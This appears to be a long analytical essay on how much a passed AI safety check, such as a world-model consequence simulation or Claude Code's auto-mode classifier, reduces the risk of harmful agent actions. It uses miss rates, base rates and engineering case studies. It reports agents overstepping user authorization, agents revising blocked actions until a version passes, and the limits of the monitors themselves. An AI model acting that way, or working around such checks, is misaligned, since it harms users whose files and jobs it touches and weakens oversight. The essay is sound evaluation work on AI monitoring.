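The measured rate of harm can change with the denominator even when the number of harmful events stays almost the same. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs had found three incidents in which its models affected outside organizations, or one per 47,000 runs. By September there were four, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the later search covered 481 million transcripts, or one incident per 120 million. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, and Anthropic explains that the models were connected to the open internet by mistake after being told they had no connection. The rate among tests with that fault must have been much higher, so neither figure would help someone about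 to run another such test.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, are more optimistic about systems that make many predictions. They argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for such systems, although the tools can't determine the probability of a single event. A company with thousands of recorded deletions could, for example, compare predicted and actual harm for each server and each type of file, and correct the predictions where the two differ. The administrator with 20 deletions can't do this and should probably check whether the decision is the same at 2% and at 5%.

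### When a pass changes the decision

Whether a risk of 0.45% is acceptable depends on the stakes. A simple rule is to go ahead if

probability of harm × cost of harm < benefit of acting

The benefit is what the action gains over the best alternative. Here, the alternative is for the administrator to inspect the directories first, and we assume that deleting them right away is worth $50 more. The highest acceptable risk is the benefit divided by the cost of harm. The next table gives the expected loss (the left side of the rule) for three possible costs of harm.

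| Cost of harm | Highest acceptable risk | Expected loss without a check | After a pass | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25% | $4 | $1 | $28 |
| $5,000 | 1% | $100 | $23 | $702 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | $2,000 | $451 | $14,035 |

If harm would cost $5,000, deleting the backups is worth the risk only after a pass. If it would cost $100,000, the expected loss after a pass is still nine times the benefit, so the administrator should inspect the directories whatever the result. If it would cost $200, the company should delete the backups even after an alarm, so there is no point in running the check.

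A pass can change the decision only if the highest acceptable risk lies between the risk after a pass and the risk before the check. In the example, that range is 0.45% to 2%, which corresponds to a harm that would cost between $2,500 and about $11,000. If the harm would cost between about $360 and $2,500, the company would delete the backups even without a check, so only an alarm could change the decision.

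The base rate matters as much as the cost of harm. Suppose harm costs $5,000 for all three kinds of deletion in the first table. The check then affects the decision only for the old backups. The agent should clear its temporary files even after an alarm, because the expected loss is $40, but it shouldn't delete an undocumented directory even after a pass, because the expected loss is $435.

Lowering the cost of harm may be easier than finding a better check. If the company keeps a copy of the backups on cheap storage for a month, a mistake that would have cost $100,000 might cost $5,000, and the same pass would then be enough. This should often be possible, because few of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible.

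The best alternative also differs between users. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run with no permission checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier's error rates are the same for both groups, but people who would otherwise review actions carefully give up more by relying on it.

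Real harms vary in severity, so the rule needs the average severity of the harms the simulation misses. A miss rate doesn't provide this, since it counts a lost log file and a lost customer database as one miss each. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity.

### Risk over many passed actions

Even a small risk per deletion adds up because agents repeat actions. At a risk of 0.45%, an average of about 4.5 in every 1,000 deletions that passed will be harmful. If the harms are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)^1000, or 99%, and it exceeds 50% after about 150 deletions. For the agent's temporary files, where the risk after a pass is 0.02%, the probability over 1,000 deletions is about 20%.

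To keep that probability at 1% for the old backups, the company would need a risk of about 0.001% per passed deletion. With a base rate of 2%, the check would have to catch at least 99.95% of harmful deletions to reach that risk, even if it never raised a false alarm.

Harms may well not be independent. Tang and colleagues found that after a session in which a developer had to correct the agent, the next session in the same project also needed a correction 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Most of the corrected behavior did no damage, but a mistaken belief about how a server is organized could plausibly lead to several harmful deletions in a row.

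The average of 4.5 harmful deletions holds whether or not they occur independently, but clustering changes how they are distributed. If harmful deletions always came in groups of ten, 1,000 passed deletions would contain 0.45 groups on average, and the probability of any harm would be about 36%. That probability is lower than it would be if harmful deletions were independent, but any harm that did occur would be much worse.

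The deletions can still be worthwhile even though the risk of harm accumulates. At $5,000 per harmful deletion, the company would expect to lose about $23,000 over 1,000 passed deletions and gain $50,000 in benefits. The simple rule works here because the losses just add up. It stops working if a single harmful deletion could put the company out of business, since later gains can't make up for that. The company then has to decide what probability of harm it can accept over the whole series and work out from that how much risk to allow for each deletion.

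## What determines whether the simulation would have shown the harm

The calculations so far assumed that the check catches 80% of harmful deletions. In a real check, that figure depends on several things going right in a row. Suppose that a reporting service reads from one of the old backup directories at the end of each month, so that deleting the directory would break the next report. The check will raise an alarm about this only if all of the following hold:

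- The service appears in the simulation. If nothing the world model reads mentions the service, no prediction will show it failing.
- The prediction reaches as far as the end of the month.
- The predicted change is right. A world model that knows about the service could still predict, wrongly, that it will switch to a newer backup.
- The judge recognizes a missing report as harm.

The probability that all four hold is a product of conditional probabilities, where each one counts only the deletions that got through the steps before it. With invented values, the 200 harmful deletions in the example would fare like this:

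| Step | Share that get through | Harmful deletions left |
|---|---|---|
| The affected thing is in the simulation | 90% | 180 |
| The prediction runs far enough ahead | 80% | 144 |
| The predicted change is right | 70% | 101 |
| The judge recognizes the harm | 95% | 96 |

Each step works most of the time, but together they catch only 96 of the 200, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 is about 0.48. With the same false-alarm rate as before, the risk after a pass would be 1.2% instead of 0.45%.

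The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. A perfect judge would raise the product only from 48% to 50%, while perfect predictions would raise it to 68%. Four equally reliable steps would each have to work about 95% of the time for the product to reach 80%, and about 99.7% of the time for it to reach 99%.

The probability for each step has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because failures tend to cluster. A badly documented server can cause trouble at every step, so the deletions that get through the first step are probably easier than average. Measuring each step on all deletions and multiplying the averages will then give a figure that is too low.

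A check can also catch harm by luck. If it raises an alarm on 10% of deletions for irrelevant reasons, it will flag about 10 of the 104 harmful ones that the chain missed, raising its measured sensitivity to 53%. These lucky catches stop some harm but don't make a pass more informative, because the check flags harmless deletions at the same 10% rate. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.47/0.9, or 0.52, which equals the share of harmful deletions that the chain misses.

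### Ariane 5 and the component missing from the simulations

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the breakup to a component that engineers had left out of their flight simulations.

The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, which measured its orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One part aligned the system before lift-off and had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an Ariane 4 requirement. This part converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert.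 The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swiveled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Engineers had simulated the complete flight many times, with different atmospheric conditions, rocket parameters and equipment failures. The simulations used much of the real equipment, but software simulated the two inertial units. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, adds that the simulations didn't account for the alignment function. More runs or a more accurate model of the atmosphere would therefore not have revealed the fault.

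The project originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated signals, but dropped the plan in 1992. The Inquiry Board found the reasons technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests and earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. A ground test of a single unit with Ariane 5's expected flight data would also have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification.

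The simulation's designers had worried that feeding artificial signals to the real units would reduce precision somewhat. The Inquiry Board thought it would have been better to accept less precision and test the whole system. Its recommendations, reproduced in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, included a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible.

An engineer could have listed the components that software replaced in the Ariane simulations, but there is no such list for a world model that works from a text description. Learned models can also lose important details on their own. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that predicts success at a task can treat two situations as equivalent even when they differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, if a robot's internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle, the robot will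 predict a clear path.

### How far ahead the prediction reaches

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested how well world models predict risks several actions ahead. They used recorded runs from digital office workflows with rules about access and confidential information, and from household tasks in a simulated home. They gave each of seven language models the history of a run and a proposed action, and asked it to predict whether a particular action in the run would break a safety rule and, if so, which one.

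A horizon of one means the proposed action itself, and a horizon of three means the action two steps later. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, and publishes a version that contains personal identifiers. Only the publication counts as risky. When the agent proposes to read the report, a model can predict the violation only at a horizon of three. The tests used horizons of up to six actions in the office workflows and three in the household tasks.

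Zhao and colleagues also gave some models the full rules for the task, others rules extracted from other examples, and, in the household tasks, some only general safety advice. They had the models either judge the later action directly or predict each step leading to it.

Several models had much lower recall, the share of risks they caught, beyond the first action, even where their accuracy stayed fairly high. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly, and some of the household results recovered at longer horizons. Predicting every intermediate step didn't reliably help. At a horizon of six, with the full rules, it gave Qwen3.5-27B higher accuracy but lower recall than direct prediction, so a developer who chose between the two methods by accuracy would have picked the one that missed more risks.

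Later harm is hard to predict partly because the world model must also predict what the agent will do next. The recorded run is only one way the task could have continued, and a sensible warning about another continuation counts as a mistake. A gate that checks every action can still stop the publication when the agent proposes it. Missing a later harm is therefore most dangerous when an early action already makes that harm unavoidable, as when an agent deletes the directory that a service will need at the end of the month.

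Errors also build up when a world model works from its own earlier predictions. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders and then carry them out at the same time. They gave a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model every player's orders for five rounds. When the model also received the true board before each round, it predicted the whole board correctly in the fifth round 68.8% of the time. When it had to start from its own previous prediction, it did so 13.2% of the time. That is close to the 15% chance that five independent predictions would all be right if each were right 68.8% of the time.

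Predicting fewer steps avoids this problem but can miss the outcome that matters. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that saw only the starting situation and relied on predictions after that. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and in 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead. When it could observe the real result of each step and replan, those rates rose to 30% and 52%. An agent can also observe and replan when it can undo its actions, but for a deletion, the first real observation may come too late.

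### When the predicted change is wrong

A world model can include the right objects, simulate far enough ahead, and still predict the wrong outcome. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that tried to take a soap bottle out of a garbage can in a simulated household. The world model had access to records of similar actions that had worked, and it predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but nothing happened. A world model used to check deletions could make the same error. Most deletions of old backups free some space and break nothing, so a model that predicts the usual result will be right about most of them but will miss the harmful ones.

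The Diplomacy experiment shows how large the effect can be. Ni and colleagues had DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, play ten rounds in a simulation where a language model predicted each new board. They then replayed the same orders in the real game engine, from 500 starting positions. A plan succeeded if the player ended with at least as many supply centers (the territories that count toward winning) as it had at the start. For comparison, DipNet played directly in the engine and succeeded 65.0% of the time.

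| World model | Orders it received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | The player's own | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | The player's own | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Every player's | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Every player's | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When GPT-6-Sol saw only the player's own orders, 16.4% of plans failed in its simulation, but 60.2% failed in the engine. Even if every plan that failed in the simulation also failed in the engine, the simulation would have caught only 27% (16.4/60.2) of the failures, and more than half of the plans that passed it would have failed in the engine.

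The replay was a hard test because DipNet couldn't adapt its orders to the real board, while its opponents could. A check that looks at one action at a time would probably do better. Diplomacy is also a competitive game, and most programs on a server aren't competing with each other. But scheduled jobs, colleagues and other agents all make changes to a server that aren't in the world model's input. The main problem in the game was not knowing what the other players would do. Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders and 20.8% of the time when given only one player's. Larger models did little to close this gap.

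The world models' predictions were also too optimistic for the actions they were used to choose. Ni and colleagues had the player choose, from several sets of orders, the one that a world model predicted would do best. The model was given only that player's orders. As the number of options grew, the predicted gain from the chosen orders rose, but the real gain did not. With more options, it is more likely that one looks good only because of a prediction error. An agent that keeps revising a blocked action until a version passes runs a similar risk, because that version may be one whose harm the world model fails to predict.

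### When the judge accepts a predicted harm

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which the simulation showed the danger and the check passed the action anyway. An agent in a simulated home had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a power strip. The check blocked the first attempt and recommended switching off the power strip. The environment didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output still described the power strip as on and next to the mug, but it now called pouring the main point of the task and the danger manageable. It gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the action passed, and the run failed its safety test.

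A judge also has to know which outcomes are unacceptable. In the household tasks, the models' recall was especially weak when they had only general advice or rules extracted from other examples. Similarly, if the company has a legal duty to keep the old backups for seven years, a world model could correctly predict that deleting them will free disk space without affecting any service, and a judge that doesn't know about the duty would pass the deletion.

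Zhao and colleagues also checked whether alarms had the right cause by comparing the rules a model expected an action to break with the rules it actually broke. Among all cases that either the model or the reference labels marked as risky, they counted how often the two named at least one rule in common. This share, too, often fell beyond the first action. A similar comparison would help developers distinguish harm that a check's simulation showed from harm that the check caught by luck.

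### What happens after the prediction

A passed simulation is evidence about one action, but harm can come from a later one. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the world model's predictions with sandbox runs. The table shows safety scores in the office workflows. A score of 100 means the agent broke no access or information rules.

| Agent's model | No check | Check with predictions | Check with sandbox runs |
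|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 82.4 |

Sandbox runs helped Gemini a great deal, but Qwen and GLM scored about the same with them as with predictions, so wrong predictions about the next action were probably not those two models' main weakness. All three models still broke rules later in their tasks.

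These scores don't measure sensitivity, and another of the experiments shows that using them as a substitute would be misleading. Zhao and colleagues reversed the check's verdicts, so that it blocked actions it had classified as safe and passed those it had classified as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and Gemini's to 100, because the agents were no longer getting much done. Qwen's task completion score fell from 82.4 with the normal check to 13.7, and Gemini's from 88.2 to 4.7.

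When its verdicts were not reversed, the check improved the safety scores of all four models tested in the office workflows, but it used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as running the agent without it. In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% with Gemini but fell with the other three models.

A forecast of no risk can also make an agent less careful. In some runs, the forecast was only advice. One agent had prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing was irreversible. The forecast listed no violations, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. Another agent, handling an appeal about a removed video, took a risk score of zero to mean that all procedural conditions had been met, and the evaluator found a violation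 there too. A third agent published a document after a forecast of zero risk without checking anything further, and no violation followed. Zhao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

If agents often take less care because they rely on the check, a pass leaves more risk than in the example. The 2% base rate there includes the effect of the agent's usual precautions. Suppose the agent usually looks inside a directory before deleting it, and this prevents half of the harm that would otherwise occur. If it stops looking, the base rate doubles to 4%, and the risk after a pass rises from 0.45% to 0.9%.

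Agents can misuse even a perfect simulation. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested nine models that could try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting, in tasks such as steering a robot arm or pushing boxes to their targets. Averaged across tasks, six of the nine did worse with the copy than without it. Making them simulate every action lowered success further. Many got stuck in loops of planning and simulating, and the runs with the most simulations tended to be the least successful. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the two newest OpenAI models did slightly better with the copy, so current models may use such a copy well.

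Qian and colleagues also noticed that the agents tended to use simulation to confirm a single guess, most visibly in questions about images, where a video model generated the simulated scenes. If the guess was wrong, the video model could still produce a plausible scene that fitted it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing guesses and comparing each with what the agent has observed. For the old backups, the agent would simulate the deletion once assuming that nothing uses the directory and once assuming that a service does, then look for evidence of which is true.

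### Estimating sensitivity from known harmful cases

The direct way to estimate sensitivity is to run the check on actions known to be harmful and count how many it flags. The estimate is uncertain when there are few cases, even if the check flags all of them.

If a check misses a share m of harmful actions, the probability that it catches all of n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest miss rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. For small m, (1 − m)^n is close to e^(−mn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, calls this the rule of three and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The next table applies the rule to checks with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

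| Harmful cases, all caught | Miss rate could be as high as | A pass might divide the odds of harm by only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 |

Thirty cases are too few to support a claim of 99% sensitivity. The cases also have to be independent, because developers learn much less from thirty variations on one incident than from thirty different incidents.

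Estimates based on imperfect results are uncertain too. Anthropic estimated a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier from 52 dangerous actions. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%, so a pass might divide the odds of harm by as much as 11 or as little as 3.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the miss rate, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian estimate that includes what people knew before the test. Suppose similar checks missed about 20% of harmful actions in the past, and developers count this experience as ten test cases with two misses. After 30 new cases without a miss, the estimate is 2 misses in 40 cases, or 5%. Without such experience, the estimate depends on an arbitrary starting point. One common choice adds one miss and one catch to the data and gives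 3.1%, while another adds half of each and gives 1.6%.

Winkler and colleagues warn that using the upper limit as a precaution can lead to a worse decision. With the upper limit of 10% as the miss rate instead of the best estimate of 5%, the expected loss from passed deletions would look about twice as large, and the company might reject a check that is worth using. The upper limit is the right number for testing a vendor's claim of 99%, but the expected loss should be calculated from the best estimate.

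No formula can correct for test cases that are easier than real ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report that found no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The result of a simulation check also depends on the world model's input. Developers often learn about harmful actions from incident reports, which name the service that broke. If they copy that detail into the test case, the affected service is always in the simulation, and the test measures only the remaining three steps. With the invented values from the start of this section, the test would show a sensitivity of 53%. If the service appeared in the world model's input only half the time in real use, the true sensitivity would be 27%. To avoid this error, developers can rebuild each case from the state of the system before the incident and let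 the check collect its own input.

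## Checks that miss the kind of harm actually at issue

The example's check catches 80% of harmful deletions on average, but its rate may be different for the particular harm an administrator is worried about. Suppose that in 160 of the 200 harmful deletions, the damage is visible in advance, for instance because a running service names the directory in its settings. In the other 40, a link inside the directory leads the deletion into live data. The check catches 98% of the visible harm but only 8% of the harm from links, because the world model reads a list of file names that doesn't show where links lead.

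| Failure mode | Harmful deletions | Caught | Passed | Risk before the check | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | 160 | 157 | 3 | 1.60% | 0.04% |
| Hidden link | 40 | 3 | 37 | 0.40% | 0.42% |
| Both | 200 | 160 | 40 | 2.00% | 0.45% |

The check still catches 160 of the 200 harmful deletions, and the total risk still falls from 2% to 0.45%. But a pass removes nearly all of the visible risk and leaves the risk from hidden links slightly higher, so hidden links account for 92% of the remaining risk. Deletions with a hidden link pass 92% of the time, compared with 88.6% for all deletions, so they make up a slightly larger share of passed deletions than of proposed ones.

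Now suppose a colleague remembers that someone moved customer files off this disk and left links behind. The administrator puts the risk of a hidden link at 5% and sees no other danger. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.92/0.9, or 1.02, for this failure mode, so the risk after the pass is 5.1%. Using the average ratio of 0.22 instead would give 1.2%, which is far too low.

### The average as a weighted sum

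In general, a check's miss rate is a weighted sum over failure modes:

miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here mᵢ is the share of harmful actions of kind i that pass, and wᵢ is the share of all harmful actions that are of kind i. In the example, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 92% = 20%. For a single failure mode, Bayes' rule gives:

risk of mode i after a pass = risk of mode i before × mᵢ / (share of all actions that pass)

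Passing a consequence simulation should lower the estimated risk of a particular kind of harm only if actions that cause that harm pass less often than actions in general. If the simulation can't detect that kind of harm, a pass is no evidence against it.

The weights depend on the agent and its work, so the same check can have a different sensitivity elsewhere. On a server where half of the harmful deletions involve hidden links, this check would catch 53% of them overall. The weights can also change over time. Suppose a newer agent detects most visible damage itself and no longer proposes 150 of the 160 visibly harmful deletions. Harm is now much rarer, at 50 of 9,850 deletions. But 40 of those 50 involve hidden links, so the sensitivity of the same, unchanged check drops to 26%, and a pass only lowers the risk from 0.51% to 0.42%.

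The split also matters when the kinds of harm differ in cost. Suppose visible harm costs $1,000 and a deletion through a hidden link costs $21,000. The 200 harmful deletions then cost $5,000 on average, the same figure at which deleting the backups after a pass was worth the risk. But the check misses mostly the expensive harms, so those it misses cost $19,400 on average. A pass therefore lowers the expected loss per deletion from $100 to $88, not to the $23 that a $5,000 average would imply. This is a 12% reduction in expected loss, although the probability of harm falls by 77%. Since acting right away is worth only $50, the administrator should inspect the directories first.

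A developer who tracks only the average may also improve the wrong thing. Catching every case of visible harm would lower the residual risk from 0.45% to 0.42%, while catching half of the hidden links would lower it to 0.26%.

### One classifier and several kinds of harm

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, not a consequence simulation, so its error rates don't apply to a world model. It is still a good example because several groups have tested it on different kinds of harmful action.

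The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March 2026 applies to one kind of harm, real cases of overreach, in which an agent did more than the user had authorized. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out, many of them disguised. Given the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a pass divides the odds of data theft by about 17, compared with about 6 for overreach. The overreach estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be as low as 9%, but that is still above the plausible range for data theft, which ends at about 7%.

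The set has only 52 cases because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that someone recorded, either when an employee refused the action or when it came to light afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to force-push, which overwrites a repository's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits. The misses therefore weren't spread evenly over the 52 actions, and we should expect a miss rate above 17% when an agent interprets a vague request too broadly.

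Anthropic's figures from August 2026 also cover kinds of harm other than the one at issue. The classifier missed 11% of the obviously dangerous commands planted in the study with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, built synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic didn't see part of Apollo's set, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known attacks. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

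Another August result comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions. None succeeded with auto mode on, but this doesn't measure the check's sensitivity, because the models resisted almost every attack by themselves. With no safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, which is less than one in 720, so there was almost nothing left for a check to catch.

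The most difficult test, from outside the company, was in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). It gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as cancelling old computing jobs for a range of ticket numbers when other people's jobs fell in the same range. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let through 81% of those 142 (95% interval 74% to 87%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorized actions. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.81/0.80, or 1.01, so on these tasks a pass gave almost no information about whether an action was authorized.

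| Harmful actions tested | Missed | A pass divides the odds of this harm by |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft | 5.7% | 17 |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | 14 |
| Planted dangerous commands | 11% | 9 |
| Overreach in real sessions | 17% | 6 |
| Overreach on ambiguous requests | 81% | 1 |

(The two August rows assume that the false-alarm rate was still 0.4%. Anthropic also changed the classifier between tests, so not all of the difference between rows comes from the kind of harm.)

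Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. That seems right, since the two figures average over very different mixes of harmful actions, and neither is auto mode's overall miss rate. Which one is relevant depends on how often a user's requests leave unclear whose files or jobs the agent may touch.

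### Harm that depends on an unstated rule

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code let through 54% of the unauthorized actions, Codex 93% and Qwen Code 80%. Each product blocked authorized actions about as often as unauthorized ones, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

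The reason was that 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved the action.

For someone deciding how far to trust a pass, these cases still count as misses, because the other person's files are gone. It is fair not to fault the classifier for them, since the rule wasn't available to any check.

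A stronger model doesn't help much when nobody has given it the relevant rule. With a stronger model from the same vendor, Codex missed 82 of 84 unauthorized actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the classifier's detailed second question in all 197 cases. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

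Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated which environment, which owner and, for most tasks, which component the agent was allowed to touch. They put the same recorded actions to each check again, with and without this sentence:

| Check | Missed, original request | A pass multiplies the odds of harm by | Missed, with permitted scope | A pass multiplies the odds of harm by |
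|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 1.2 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Codex | 92% | 1.0 | 20–26% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 1.1 | 20% | 0.2 |

With one added sentence, a pass went from worthless to fairly strong evidence, even though the checks stayed the same. These are best-case figures, since Yang and colleagues derived the sentences from the same answer key that labeled the actions, and a real user might forget a rule or state it wrongly. The Claude Code figures also rest on only 24 unauthorized actions, and the checks missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs with the original requests.

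Yang and colleagues also ran a common checking procedure with nine language models. With explicit rules, its overall miss rate fell from 58% to 9%, but it still missed 60% of unauthorized job cancellations, no better than before. A cancellation command often contains only a job number, and the procedure left out the earlier tool output that showed who owned the job. Once the models could read that output, they missed 4% of these cancellations. The overall figure of 9% was correct, but it would have badly misled anyone worried about a colleague's running job being cancelled.

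The added sentence also changed what the agents did. With the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 of each product's 128 tasks ended with unauthorized changes. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the permitted scope stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions. A clear request can therefore lower the base rate of a particular harm as well as the rate at which a check misses it.

### When the test is taken

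A check's sensitivity can also depend on when it runs. PCR tests for COVID-19 look for the virus's genetic material in a nose or throat swab, and in the first days after infection there may be too little of it to find. In *Variation in False-Negative Rate of … SARS-CoV-2 Tests* (2020), Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues pooled seven studies with 1,330 samples to estimate how the miss rate changes from day to day. They assumed no false positives and an 11.2% risk of infection, the rate among household contacts of known patients in Shenzhen.

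| Days since exposure | Infected people who test negative | Risk of infection after a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11.2% |
| 3 | about 97% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 67% | 7.8% |
| 5 (symptoms typically begin) | 38% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 2.5% |

A negative test three days after exposure was almost no evidence that a nurse was uninfected, yet hospitals short of staff were using such results to send people back to work. World models have a similar weakness when they miss a larger share of harms that lie several actions ahead, because a passed simulation is then weaker evidence that those harms won't occur.

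The early part of this curve rests on very little data. Two physicians noted in a comment on the article that the only tests from before symptoms began were four negative results from a single patient. When another reader reran the analysis without that patient's study, the interval for the miss rate on day 1 widened from exactly 100% to between 40% and 100%. Kucirka replied that the extrapolation still carried an important clinical message, but accepted that other modeling choices would have shown more of the uncertainty. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2*, a later cohort study of 60 people with symptoms, found a similar pattern, with a miss rate of 34% on the day symptoms began, 11% four days later, and higher but very uncertain rates before symptoms. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but the exact numbers for the first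 four days are unreliable.

An average miss rate doesn't show how much the rate varies between studies. *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19*, a review of 34 studies, found an average of 13% but estimated that the rate in a new study could be anywhere from 2% to 54%. If the test gave no false positives, a negative result would divide the odds of infection by 50 at a 2% miss rate, but by less than 2 at a 54% miss rate.

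Whether a negative result is a miss can also depend on the question being asked. Kucirka and colleagues found that the miss rate rose again to 66% by day 21, but some of the people counted as missed may have cleared the virus by then. Their negative results could be correct if a doctor is asking whether they are still infectious, but are misses if a contact tracer is asking whether they ever had COVID-19.

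Human reviewers can also miss the harm they are supposed to catch. In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the accident investigation's summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the foam breached the heat shield on the wing's leading edge. The shuttle broke apart during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

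Engineers had seen the strike on film the day after launch and tried to predict the damage while Columbia was in orbit. Their main tool was Crater, an equation that estimates how deep debris will dig into the tiles covering the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced Crater to a 1966 formula for tiny meteoroids. Engineers had later adapted it to tiles and checked it against tests with pieces of foam and ice no larger than 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested anything that large because nobody believed such a piece could hit the shuttle.

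The Crater model did predict dangerous damage, at least to the tiles. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the briefing that Boeing's engineers prepared during the flight, lists a predicted damage depth of 4.7 inches for tiles no more than 2.8 inches thick. This was an alarm in the terms used here. The engineers discounted it because Crater didn't account for the tiles' denser and stronger bottom layer, and because it had predicted more damage than actually occurred in tests with small debris.

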